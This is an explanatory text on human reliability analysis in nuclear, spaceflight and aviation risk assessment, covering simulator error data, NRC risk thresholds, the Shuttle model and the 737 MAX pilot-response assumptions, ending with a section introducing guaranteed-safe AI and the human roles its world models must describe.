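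HuREX has much more data on the subject. By 2022 it had about 45,000 rows from simulators of the APR1400, a Korean reactor with a fully digital control room. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method analysts use to apply these data. EMBRACE's nominal error probability for reading a simple value is 0.00011, about one ninth of THERP's 0.001 for a digital display. For operating a simple control it is 0.0018, close to THERP's values for choosing the wrong switch.

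The low figure for reading a value needs some caution. Five other tasks, including checking an alarm and reading a graph, have exactly the same figure, so it probably was not measured separately for each. Establishing 0.00011 as an upper bound would take about 27,000 error-free trials, more than half the rows in the database for all tasks combined. EMBRACE allows for this uncertainty by assigning an error factor of 10 to HEPs below 0.001, which would widen the range for reading a value just enough to include THERP's figure.

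EMBRACE also has a measured spread for how long crews take. The probability of running out of time is

1 − Φ(ln(*Ta*/*Tr*)/0.34),

where *Ta* is the time available, *Tr* is the time a typical crew requires, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A crew with 40 minutes for a 20-minute task would fail about 2% of the time. The 0.34 came from the APR1400 simulators, and it implies that 90% of crews' times lie within a threefold range. This constant may not transfer to a more confusing accident, in which crews' times could differ more. If it were 0.6, for example, the 2% would rise to about 12%.

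Researchers have also begun to use AI in HRA. The 2026 study of EMBRACE is mostly about software that breaks down procedures and does the calculations. AI agents looked for weaknesses in its screens, and five human experts checked the findings. This work could prevent analysts' slips, but it did not test whether the HEPs were correct. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, claim that combining AI with models of human thinking markedly improves predictions. They also say that the field still lacks good data, relies on expert judgment and needs rigorous validation, which makes the size of any improvement hard to judge. AI may well increase the number of usable trials by helping to sort reports or score videos, but it cannot add trials of accidents that crews have never faced in simulators or plants.

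### From the simulator to a real accident

Simulator data is worth taking seriously because a full-scope simulator has the same controls and procedures as the plant, and licensed crews use it with their usual colleagues. Errors such as skipping a line or turning the wrong switch depend heavily on the layout of the page or panel, which is the same in both places. Real emergencies are so rare that only simulators let researchers watch many crews deal with the same one. Steam generator tubes have ruptured at several plants, and Xing and colleagues include a comparison of how long crews took to isolate the generator in real and simulated events. Such comparisons can check the timing, but there are too few real events to check a small HEP.

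On the other hand, a crew in a training session expects something to go wrong, knows that instructors are watching, and may have practiced a similar accident the same week. This should make it faster and more careful than a crew surprised on an ordinary night. The odds of omission were lower for accidents in the current training program, which is some evidence for this.

Decisions with serious consequences are probably the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. Bleed and feed releases radioactive water inside the reactor building, which then needs a long and expensive cleanup, whereas after a simulated release the instructor only has to reset the computer. In 1985, the operators at Davis-Besse held off from such drastic cooling even though their procedure required it. Xing and Chang list reluctance to act because of economic harm or injury among the conditions that cause failures. A rate of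 0.04 from training sessions leaves out most of the effect of this reluctance.

Simulators can also make crews look worse than they are. Instructors choose difficult scenarios because crews learn little from easy ones, and a session may end before the crew has time to discover its mistake. Most HuREX recordings from digital control rooms last less than 40 minutes, which is one reason they contain few recoveries.

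The data are also limited by what training covers. Kim and colleagues note that typical sessions do not include large earthquakes, control room fires or much work outside the control room, so analysts need expert judgment or other research for those. Bye expects the procedures to fit the state of the plant less well after the first hour of an emergency, just as the crew begins to tire. He also found that teamwork mattered more as the accidents became more complex, but EMBRACE gives crew dynamics a multiplier of 1, which means no effect.

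The case for transferring simulator error rates is therefore strongest for reading instruments and operating controls in familiar accidents, and weakest for costly decisions in confusing ones. An analyst could correct for the difference with error counts from enough real accidents, but would then have much less need for the simulator. Bye said that data could not replace HRA methods, except perhaps in well-defined situations.

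## How nuclear regulators use the numbers

In a plant model, the analyst multiplies the human error probability (HEP) for an action by the frequency of the event that calls for it. Suppose a disturbance occurs 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, and damages the core unless the crew takes one action. An HEP of 0.01 for that action gives a core damage frequency of 0.00005 a year, and an HEP of 0.1 gives 0.0005.

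The NRC's guideline for core damage is 0.0001 a year for the whole plant, which is a benchmark rather than a legal limit. With the lower HEP, the frequency of this sequence alone is half the guideline. With the higher one, it is five times the guideline. The sequence reaches the guideline at an HEP of 0.02, only twice the lower estimate, and in Kirwan's test more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

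Wider uncertainty bounds can also raise the reported risk, even when the median stays the same, because the NRC's 2005 guidance on good practice in HRA asks for mean values. If the 0.01 is a median with an error factor of 3, the mean is 0.0125 and the core damage frequency is 0.00006. With an error factor of 10, the mean is 0.027 and the frequency is 0.00013, which is above the guideline.

The NRC also uses PRA results to decide whether a plant may change its equipment or procedures. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase in core damage frequency of less than 0.000001 a year counts as very small, and an increase of more than 0.00001 a year is normally too large. For increases between the two, the operator has to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below 0.0001 a year.

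HRA has difficulty distinguishing changes this small. In the example, a new procedure would reach the lower limit by raising the HEP from 0.01 to 0.0102, and the upper limit by raising it to 0.012. Researchers would need roughly 40,000 trials of each procedure to reliably detect the difference between 0.01 and 0.012. The worksheets are also too coarse to represent that difference. The smallest penalty in SPAR-H would double the HEP to 0.02 and add 0.00005 a year, five times the upper limit.

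### Screening, ranking and sensitivity studies

Analysts have several ways to avoid relying on a single estimate, such as starting with pessimistic screening values. The NRC recommends a human error probability of at least 0.1 for any one action during an accident, and a joint probability of at least 0.05 for several failed actions in the same sequence.

The joint value matters because PRA software discards sequences whose frequency falls below a cutoff. Suppose the disturbance in the example leads to core damage only if the crew fails at three actions, each with an HEP of 0.01. If the analyst treats the failures as independent, the sequence has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ a year, the software discards it, and nobody considers whether one misunderstanding could cause all three failures. With the joint screening value of 0.05, the frequency is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so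 the sequence stays in the results and the analyst has to examine it.

The NRC warns that screening values left in the finished model draw attention to the wrong actions and make everything else seem less important. Overestimating the probability of an error is therefore not automatically safe, and the crew studies found that no method consistently overestimates it.

Analysts also calculate importance measures, which rank the events in the model. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from sequences in which a given event occurs. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if that event were certain. In the small event tree with the emergency pump and the backup pump, the measures depend on the crew's HEP as follows:

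| Crew's HEP | Share of core damage involving the crew's failure | Share involving the backup pump's failure | Rise in core damage if the crew always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17% | 83% | 167 times |
| 0.01 | 67% | 33% | 67 times |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 10 times |

The share shows how much the plant could gain from a more reliable crew, and the last column shows how much it would lose if the crew became unreliable. A manager would buy a better pump if the human error probability (HEP) were 0.001, but would improve the training if it were 0.01. The order changes at an HEP of about 0.005, so a ranking of people against equipment depends on how accurate the HEP is.

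In a sensitivity study, the analyst changes an HEP and recalculates the risk. For errors made before an accident, the NRC says the upper bound is typically 10 to 100 times the lower bound. If the HEP in the first example ranged a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, the core damage frequency would range from 0.000005 to 0.0005. The analyst can also give every uncertain probability in the model a distribution, draw values at random thousands of times, and report the spread of the totals.

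In a discussion of very low human error probabilities (HEPs), EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) suggests that the analyst find the HEP at which the decision would change, then consider whether the true HEP could plausibly be that high. This is a better use of weak data than defending a point estimate. If the decision changes only at an HEP of 0.5, a rough argument about training and time is enough. If it changes at 0.02, as in the example, such an argument can't settle the matter, and the decision has to be made on other grounds.

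### Floors, barriers and margins

Multiplying several small human error probabilities can produce an implausibly low joint probability. The NRC therefore suggested in 2005 that the joint probability of all the human errors in one sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without a justification. It reasoned that analysts cannot rule out causes they do not normally model, "even a heart attack".

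EPRI asked American power companies what floor they set on the joint probability of several errors, and received seven replies from six companies. Some used no floor. Others used 0.00001, 0.000001 or 0.0000005, depending on the plant, the number of errors and the time available. Two identical plants could therefore have different calculated risks because their owners had chosen different floors. EPRI proposed a floor of 0.00001 when dependence between the errors is low, 0.000001 when it is very low, and none when the errors are independent. To count as independent, the actions must serve different safety functions at different times, with a successful action in between that shows the crew understands the plant again.

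Nobody has measured any of these values. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) write in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that 0.00001 and 0.000001 have no particular technical basis but are convenient because they match common decision thresholds. Supporting the lower value with data would take three million trials without an error.

The floors can still change how a finding is graded. The NRC grades inspection findings by color, with green for very low risk and white for the next level up, which starts at an increase of 0.000001. EPRI reported that the 0.00001 floor had turned some findings white that would otherwise have been green. This happened especially with events during shutdown, when safety often depends on the crew and people may have helped cause the event.

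A floor can also make the model count one cause twice. Presley and colleagues imagine two sequences that begin with the same disturbance and the same two human errors but differ in the third error. Suppose the floor represents a crew member's heart attack, with a probability of 0.00001. The model applies the floor to each sequence and adds the two values, so the heart attack contributes 0.00002, although a single heart attack would account for both sequences.

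Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main model and apply it only in a sensitivity study. If the result stays within the guideline, the analyst records this and stops. If not, the analyst identifies the sequences responsible and writes a detailed account of each, covering what the crew would see, who could catch a mistake and how much time they would have. The decision-maker then weighs these accounts against the number. Presley works for EPRI, whose members would benefit from lower calculated risks, but the proposal has an advantage for safety too. Because a floor represents unknown causes, it gives a plant nothing to fix, while a written account may reveal a specific problem such as a missing alarm.

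The worry behind the floors is still justified. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination. A PRA leaves out most such failures. It assumes, for instance, that a valve is either open or shut, and that operators trust and follow their procedures.

Regulators handle such gaps with protections outside the PRA. Defense in depth means having several barriers, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building, so that one failure does not release radioactivity. Safety margins provide extra capacity, such as a vessel's ability to withstand more pressure than any expected accident would produce. Both help even if an HEP is wrong by a factor of 100, and the NRC requires plants to preserve them whatever the PRA result. However, they still depend partly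 on people. Presley and colleagues point out that a badly run organization can weaken the equipment and the crew at the same time.

### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

The argument over how to read such totals began with WASH-1400, the study for which Swain and Guttmann supplied the HEPs. It estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary, written for the public, compared the risk of reactor accidents with that of other disasters, including meteorite strikes.

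The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them, partly because nobody knew how to quantify common causes that make several safeguards fail together. The group also thought the executive summary described the study poorly and lent itself to misuse in the debate over nuclear power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

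The Lewis group still recommended wider use of event trees and fault trees, and complained that the NRC had paid too little attention to what the study found about relative risks. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as major contributors to risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and a misinformed crew caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had been right about which kinds of accident to worry about, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

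### Comparisons and absolute totals

This episode is probably the best evidence for the defenders of HRA, who value it mainly for comparing options, such as which procedure to rewrite first. In its guidance, the NRC likewise tells analysts to check that human error probabilities are reasonable relative to one another before considering their absolute values.

Comparing designs also requires less accuracy. Suppose one design gives the crew 10 minutes to diagnose a fault and another gives them 30. THERP's nominal curve gives an HEP of 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Even if the second figure were ten times too low, and the true value were 0.01, the second design's HEP would still be a tenth of the first's.

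Defenders can add that leaving people out of the analysis is the same as setting the HEP to zero, and giving the crew no credit is the same as setting it to one. In the example at the start of this section, an HEP of one would mean a core damage frequency of 0.005 a year, 50 times the guideline. A rough estimate is usually closer to the truth than either extreme. A reviewer can also challenge an explicit number more easily than an engineer's assurance that the crew will cope.

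Critics reply that regulators use the totals as absolute estimates as well as for comparison, for example when they check a plant's total against a guideline of 0.0001 a year. The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 look more like a comparison because they apply to a change in risk, but that change is the difference between two totals, not their ratio. If the original HEP is ten times too high, the ratio may still be right while the difference is ten times too large.

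A published total is also easily separated from its conditions. A figure of 0.00005 a year holds only if the instruments are reliable, the procedures fit the accident and the crew follows them, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot know that. Operating experience cannot correct the figure soon either, because similar plants would have to run for about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to support a core damage frequency of 0.0001 a year.

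The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to disagreements between analysts and between methods with guidance on good practice and, in 2006, a review of the methods. These documents help a reviewer spot a poor analysis, but they cannot supply the missing error rates. The critics are right that the absolute totals are unreliable, though the numbers can still be used to compare similar actions within one model, as the defenders argue. A decision based on a threshold is sound only when a tenfold error in the human error probability would not move the result across the threshold.

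### US licensing rules in 2026

American regulators are giving PRA a larger role. The NRC's two established licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), both routes remained prescriptive even as the NRC explored using risk assessment from the mid-2000s.

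A third route, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes it as an alternative for future commercial plants, including those not cooled by ordinary water. It is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain in force. "Risk-informed" means that regulators consider the PRA together with other evidence, such as safety margins, instead of relying on it alone. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes PRA as central to how the NRC evaluates Part 53 applications.

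HRA is difficult in practice for a new type of reactor because the human error probabilities (HEPs) have to describe crews that do not exist yet, in a control room where nobody has worked. Some new designs require less action from their operators in the first hours of an accident, which would make the HEPs less important, but an analyst has to show this for each design.

A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026 (*Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). On July 1 the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that would let applicants and existing plants use risk-informed approaches instead of traditional requirements, including for safety analyses. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Fixed requirements protect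 a plant when its HEP estimates are too low, though some of the conservatism may well be unnecessary.

More reliance on PRA also means more work for its reviewers, because HEPs depend heavily on the analyst's choices. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC is losing staff at an unusual rate and faces a proposed cut of nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced.

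## Human error and pilot response in aerospace risk assessment

Spacecraft and airliners both depend on people to respond correctly when equipment fails, but the two industries account for those people differently in their safety assessments. NASA estimates human error probabilities (HEPs) for astronauts and ground staff, mostly with methods from the nuclear industry. Aviation regulators have let manufacturers assume that trained pilots will respond correctly to a failure, as long as that response is reasonable to expect. Boeing relied on this assumption when it assessed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

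### How NASA came to estimate human error

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace programs in the early 1960s, so NASA was well placed to lead the world in PRA. NASA admits in its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* that it did not. According to a legend repeated there, someone asked early in the Apollo project how likely the astronauts were to reach the moon and return safely, and the answer was so discouraging that NASA lost interest in such calculations.

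After the Challenger accident of 1986, a congressional committee concluded that NASA could not direct its resources effectively without estimating the probability of failures. A second review recommended probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in January 1988. NASA began using PRA that year and added more human reliability analysis (HRA) as its model of the Space Shuttle grew.

Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA*, looked for methods suitable for new spacecraft among the roughly 50 available. NASA wanted to start immediately, and export rules meant that only US citizens could examine its designs, so the team ruled out any method that few Americans knew how to use. They acknowledged that this eliminated some very good methods. They recommended THERP, CREAM, SPAR-H and NARA, the version of HEART for nuclear plants.

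These methods were the most practical, but not necessarily the most accurate. Chandler and colleagues knew of one validation of THERP's human error probabilities and none of CREAM's. NARA had only an informal check, and no industry had yet used it. SPAR-H's own developers had compared its base rates with those of other methods.

Under the guidance, analysts should include errors of commission as well as omission, and errors made before an accident as well as during it. NASA's records support this. Over ten years, earlier mistakes in work such as design, inspection and maintenance contributed to about 57% of its most serious mishaps, while mistakes that started a mishap or were made after it began contributed to about 24%.

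NASA's procedures guide represents a crew's response as a branch in an event tree, much as a nuclear PRA does. Chandler and colleagues extend one of the guide's examples, in which a system stops running and the crew has to restore it. They split the crew's failure into failing to diagnose the problem, with an invented HEP of 0.001, and failing to carry out the recovery, with an HEP of 0.003. The total is about 0.004.

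As a shortcut, the International Space Station program gave every human error in its accident scenarios a probability of 0.001. This is better than leaving people out of the model, but it cannot show which tasks most need improvement, because it treats easy and hard tasks as equally reliable.

### Crew error in the Shuttle's risk assessment

*Human Reliability Assessments*, by DeMott and Bigler, describes the two stages of the Shuttle analysts' work. The analysts first took a screening human error probability from a table based on THERP, according to the time available and the working conditions. They then analyzed the most important errors with a modified version of CREAM. CREAM did not cover dependence or uncertainty, so they used THERP's treatment of both. In 2006 the Shuttle model contained roughly 200 human errors, and the analysts had used THERP screening for about 80% of them.

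Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report the results. The five most likely ways to lose the crew and vehicle were:

| Cause of the loss | Probability per mission | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meteoroids or orbital debris strike the Shuttle | 1 in 277 | 31% |
| A main engine fails catastrophically | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Debris during launch damages the heat shield | 1 in 840 | 10% |
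| The crew makes an error during entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| A solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |
| All causes, including those not listed | 1 in 85 | 100% |

The figure for crew error, 0.00082, is the probability that an error during the return to Earth destroys the vehicle, not the HEP for a single task. It mainly represents errors of commission shortly before landing, such as descending too fast at touchdown. The figure was 1 in 910 (about 0.0011) in an earlier version of the model, and the analysts lowered it by combining the HEPs from CREAM with data from landings and simulators.

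Landing is a good task for this kind of update because pilots practice it often and instruments record their rate of descent, which provides more evidence than most reactor emergencies do.

Hamlin and colleagues point out that the overall result agrees with experience. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 missions, or 1 in 65, and the model gave 1 in 85. But this agreement barely tests the estimate for crew error, because a leaking rocket joint destroyed Challenger and launch debris fatally damaged Columbia. The other 127 missions landed safely. That record is compatible, by the 3/*n* rule, with a crew-error probability as high as 0.024, nearly 30 times the estimate.

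If the true probability of a fatal crew error were ten times higher than estimated, the total risk would rise to about 1 in 52, outside the 90% range of 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 that Hamlin and colleagues give for it.

*The Importance of HRA in Human Space Flight* emphasizes that astronauts and ground staff can also prevent a loss. After the Columbia accident, NASA gave crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit and planned for their rescue. The estimated risk from launch debris fell from 0.004 to 0.0012, and Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of the reduction, 0.0014, to these measures. This is more than the whole risk from crew error during entry. Inspection and rescue also depend on equipment, but an analysis that counted only the crew's mistakes would have missed a large benefit of having people there.

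The 2009 model did not explicitly represent work on the ground before launch, although some equipment failure rates included its effects. NASA's mishap records suggest that many of the important human errors occur during this work.

### What is hard to transfer from reactors

Chandler and colleagues warn that a method developed for the nuclear industry may not fit spaceflight. It may leave out conditions that only astronauts face, its error rates and multipliers may not apply in space, and it may assume a different time scale.

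In weightlessness, astronauts have to secure themselves, their tools and whatever they are working on, which adds steps to even simple tasks and affects speed and precision. Their muscles also weaken, so a hatch that was easy to open in the first week may be difficult after several months. Isolation and poor sleep can affect memory and concentration. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness, but its developers chose that value for reactor operators who go home after a shift, not for a crew on a 30-month trip to Mars.

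Spacecraft crews can have either less or more time to respond than the reactor crews THERP's diagnosis curve describes. On that curve, a reactor crew has no chance of diagnosing an event within one minute, but a Shuttle pilot sometimes had only seconds to correct a landing. A crew on a Mars mission might have weeks to deal with a slow leak, and the curve isn't based on problems that develop so slowly.

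A small crew has fewer people to catch a mistake. Suppose an astronaut makes an error with a probability of 0.01 and mission control misses it one time in ten. In Earth orbit, the error goes uncorrected with a probability of 0.001. Near Mars, a radio signal can take about 20 minutes each way. If the crew has to correct the error within half an hour, mission control's reply would arrive too late, and the probability is 0.01 again. Another astronaut could check the work, but two people who have trained together for a year and are equally tired may well make the same mistake.

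Chandler and colleagues ask analysts to document how each space condition relates to the PSFs in their method, but let each program decide whether to change the HEPs. This is reasonable given the lack of data, but it means two programs could treat the same condition differently.

When DeMott and Bigler analyzed Orion, NASA's capsule for trips beyond Earth orbit, its equipment and procedures were still under development, so they interviewed astronauts, flight directors and other staff about earlier missions. They assumed that NASA would train its crews and write its procedures as well as before, and said that NASA would have to verify this later. They limited the early analysis to actions the crew must perform to prevent a failure, because there were too many possible wrong actions to list. But the largest crew risk in the Shuttle model was a wrong action. Orion's crew can't make that particular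 error because the capsule lands under parachutes, but they could still make others.

Air traffic control has a more thorough adaptation, the Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), which Barry Kirwan and Huw Gibson developed in the 2000s for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. CARA works like HEART, but its tasks are those of a controller, such as noticing that two aircraft are on conflicting courses, and some of its HEPs are based on air traffic control data. An analyst still has to judge how bad the conditions are, but does not have to decide which reactor task is most like the controller's.

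### How certification counts on the pilot

An airliner's manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design is safe enough even when equipment fails. It starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list possible failures and classify each one by its effect on the flight. The worse the effect, the less often the failure may happen. These are the usual limits for the three most serious classes:

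| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a few serious injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

The hazard classification depends on how the pilots respond. If a fault pushes the nose down and they correct it at once, the effect is some extra work, so the hazard is major. If they do nothing, the aircraft crashes and the hazard is catastrophic. Assuming a correct response therefore allows the same fault to happen 10,000 times as often. It can also remove the need for backup equipment, because a single failure is allowed to cause a major hazard but not a catastrophic one.

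FAA guidance from 1988 lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognize it and the response is not too demanding. This sets the human error probability (HEP) to zero in a calculation. The assumption depends partly on showing that the controls and warnings are designed to minimize crew errors.

The approach has some advantages. Pilots train for many failures, and a manufacturer can test in a simulator whether a particular response is reasonable. Regulators also lacked a good alternative. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method was available to estimate the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory either. But it also said the industry needed better ways to check how crews respond to failures.

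### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could activate it.

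*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, issued the report while the investigations of the two crashes were still under way.

Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the force on the control column by adjusting the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel and, if the movement continued, would follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off its electric motor. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as major.

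The FAA's guidance also used the word "immediate" without specifying a number of seconds. Investigators for the U.S. House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds. They also found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The classification therefore depended on a few seconds' difference in a pilot's reaction time.

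Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but on only part of the failure. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw a wheel beside them turning, felt the column become heavier, and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

In a real aircraft, a false sensor reading that triggered MCAS would also set off other warnings. The captain's control column would shake to warn of a stall, and messages would warn that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots evaluate the hazard again, but it kept the same classification.

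Three crews later faced the complete failure, the first on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, the column shook throughout the flight, and MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the wing flaps. The pilots countered it several times before they noticed the pattern. The captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

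The next crew to fly the same aircraft had the same fault. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their instruments. They countered the first two times MCAS pushed the nose down, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly all of these movements but not the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

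In November the FAA told pilots how a false reading could affect the aircraft and instructed them to leave the stabilizer motor off. The third crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, therefore had information that the first two lacked. The left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement by MCAS. After the second, the crew discussed the stabilizer motor switches and apparently turned the motor off, but the aircraft was still pointing down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the crash, the motor seems to have been on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

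None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions and what happened. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect pilots. It noted a similar problem in the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify what was wrong.

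The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, also examined the certification. In October 2019 it reported that nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function and that information about it was spread across many documents. It criticized Boeing for reusing assumptions from earlier aircraft without checking them enough. These problems help explain how engineers could test pilots' response to a moving stabilizer but not to the fault that moved it.

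### What an error probability would have added

Boeing based the classification on an assumed pilot response, not on an estimate from THERP or SPAR-H, so the accidents are not evidence against either method. The accidents show that an important part of the safety argument depended on a claim about pilot behavior that Boeing had not tested under realistic conditions. Design, training and maintenance also contributed, so a better assumption about the pilots would not necessarily have prevented the accidents.

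An HEP could still have shown how reliable the pilots had to be for the argument to hold. Suppose a fault happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major hazard, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to counter it. To keep crashes below one in a billion flight hours, the crew would have to fail less than once in every 10,000 faults. Kelly and Boring give HEPs that low only for exceptionally good performance.

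The reaction times raise the same doubt. If a typical pilot takes four seconds, ten is too long, and pilots vary as much as Korean researchers found reactor crews do, about one pilot in 285 would react too late, which is 35 times the acceptable rate. Pilots may vary less than reactor crews because they are reacting to a movement they can feel, or more when several warnings go off at once. An analyst would have had to find out how much pilots vary, unless they assumed that pilots act immediately.

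Assigning an HEP would not have corrected the incomplete test, however. An analyst who knew only about the turning wheel and the heavier column would have had no reason to apply SPAR-H's multiplier for misleading displays. As with the misleading panel at Halden, somebody had to work out everything the crew would see and test crews under those conditions.

### Changes since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about pilots, taking into account every warning pilots might receive, and to require the same of other manufacturers. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors specialists on better ways to test such assumptions, and then add these methods to its rules. The remaining recommendations concerned informing foreign regulators and designing systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

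The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the design. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They must also train for the failure in a simulator. The new design depends much less on pilots responding quickly and correctly, so a wrong assumption about how they respond would do less harm.

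In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers that make significant changes to an existing airliner to consider realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments. It also barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying a new airliner without a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide what to do first. Congress later exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX from this ban, provided that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

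The FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments in August 2024. The rule requires manufacturers to give the crew the information they need to respond to unsafe conditions in time, and to design controls and warnings that minimize further errors. Manufacturers can still assume in their assessments that the crew will respond correctly if they have evaluated the task and found it reasonable. The safety of the design therefore depends on how realistic that evaluation is.

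## Basing AI safety guarantees on quantified human behavior

The safety classification of the 737 MAX depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond to a fault. Anyone who wants to guarantee that an AI system is safe will also have to make assumptions about people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers write their assumptions into a mathematical model and prove the system safe relative to it.

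### What the guarantee consists of

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches with three components. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian less than once in a billion hours. The world model describes the consequences of anything the system might do. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that other people can inspect.

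The best result would be a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. The verifier might instead prove that the probability of a violation stays below some limit, or compute an estimate that approaches such a limit the longer the verifier runs. Each result holds only as far as the world model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver is probably reliable on those roads, but other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

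With a written model, regulators can also dispute specific assumptions. In industries that use PRA, developers have to state the assumptions behind their results, and regulators can reject any they find unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same kind of oversight for AI.

### Where people enter the world model

People can affect the safety of an AI system in several roles. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss medical advice, self-driving cars and the screening of DNA orders as possible applications. The details below are invented.

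| Role | Example | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| User | A patient follows an AI system's advice about a drug | How often patients misread the advice or leave out a symptom |
| Bystander | A pedestrian stands at the curb as a self-driving car approaches | When the pedestrian might step out |
| Attacker | A customer orders the DNA of a pathogen in harmless-looking pieces | What the attacker is able to do |
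| Reviewer | An engineer approves code that an AI system wrote | How often the engineer misses a harmful change |

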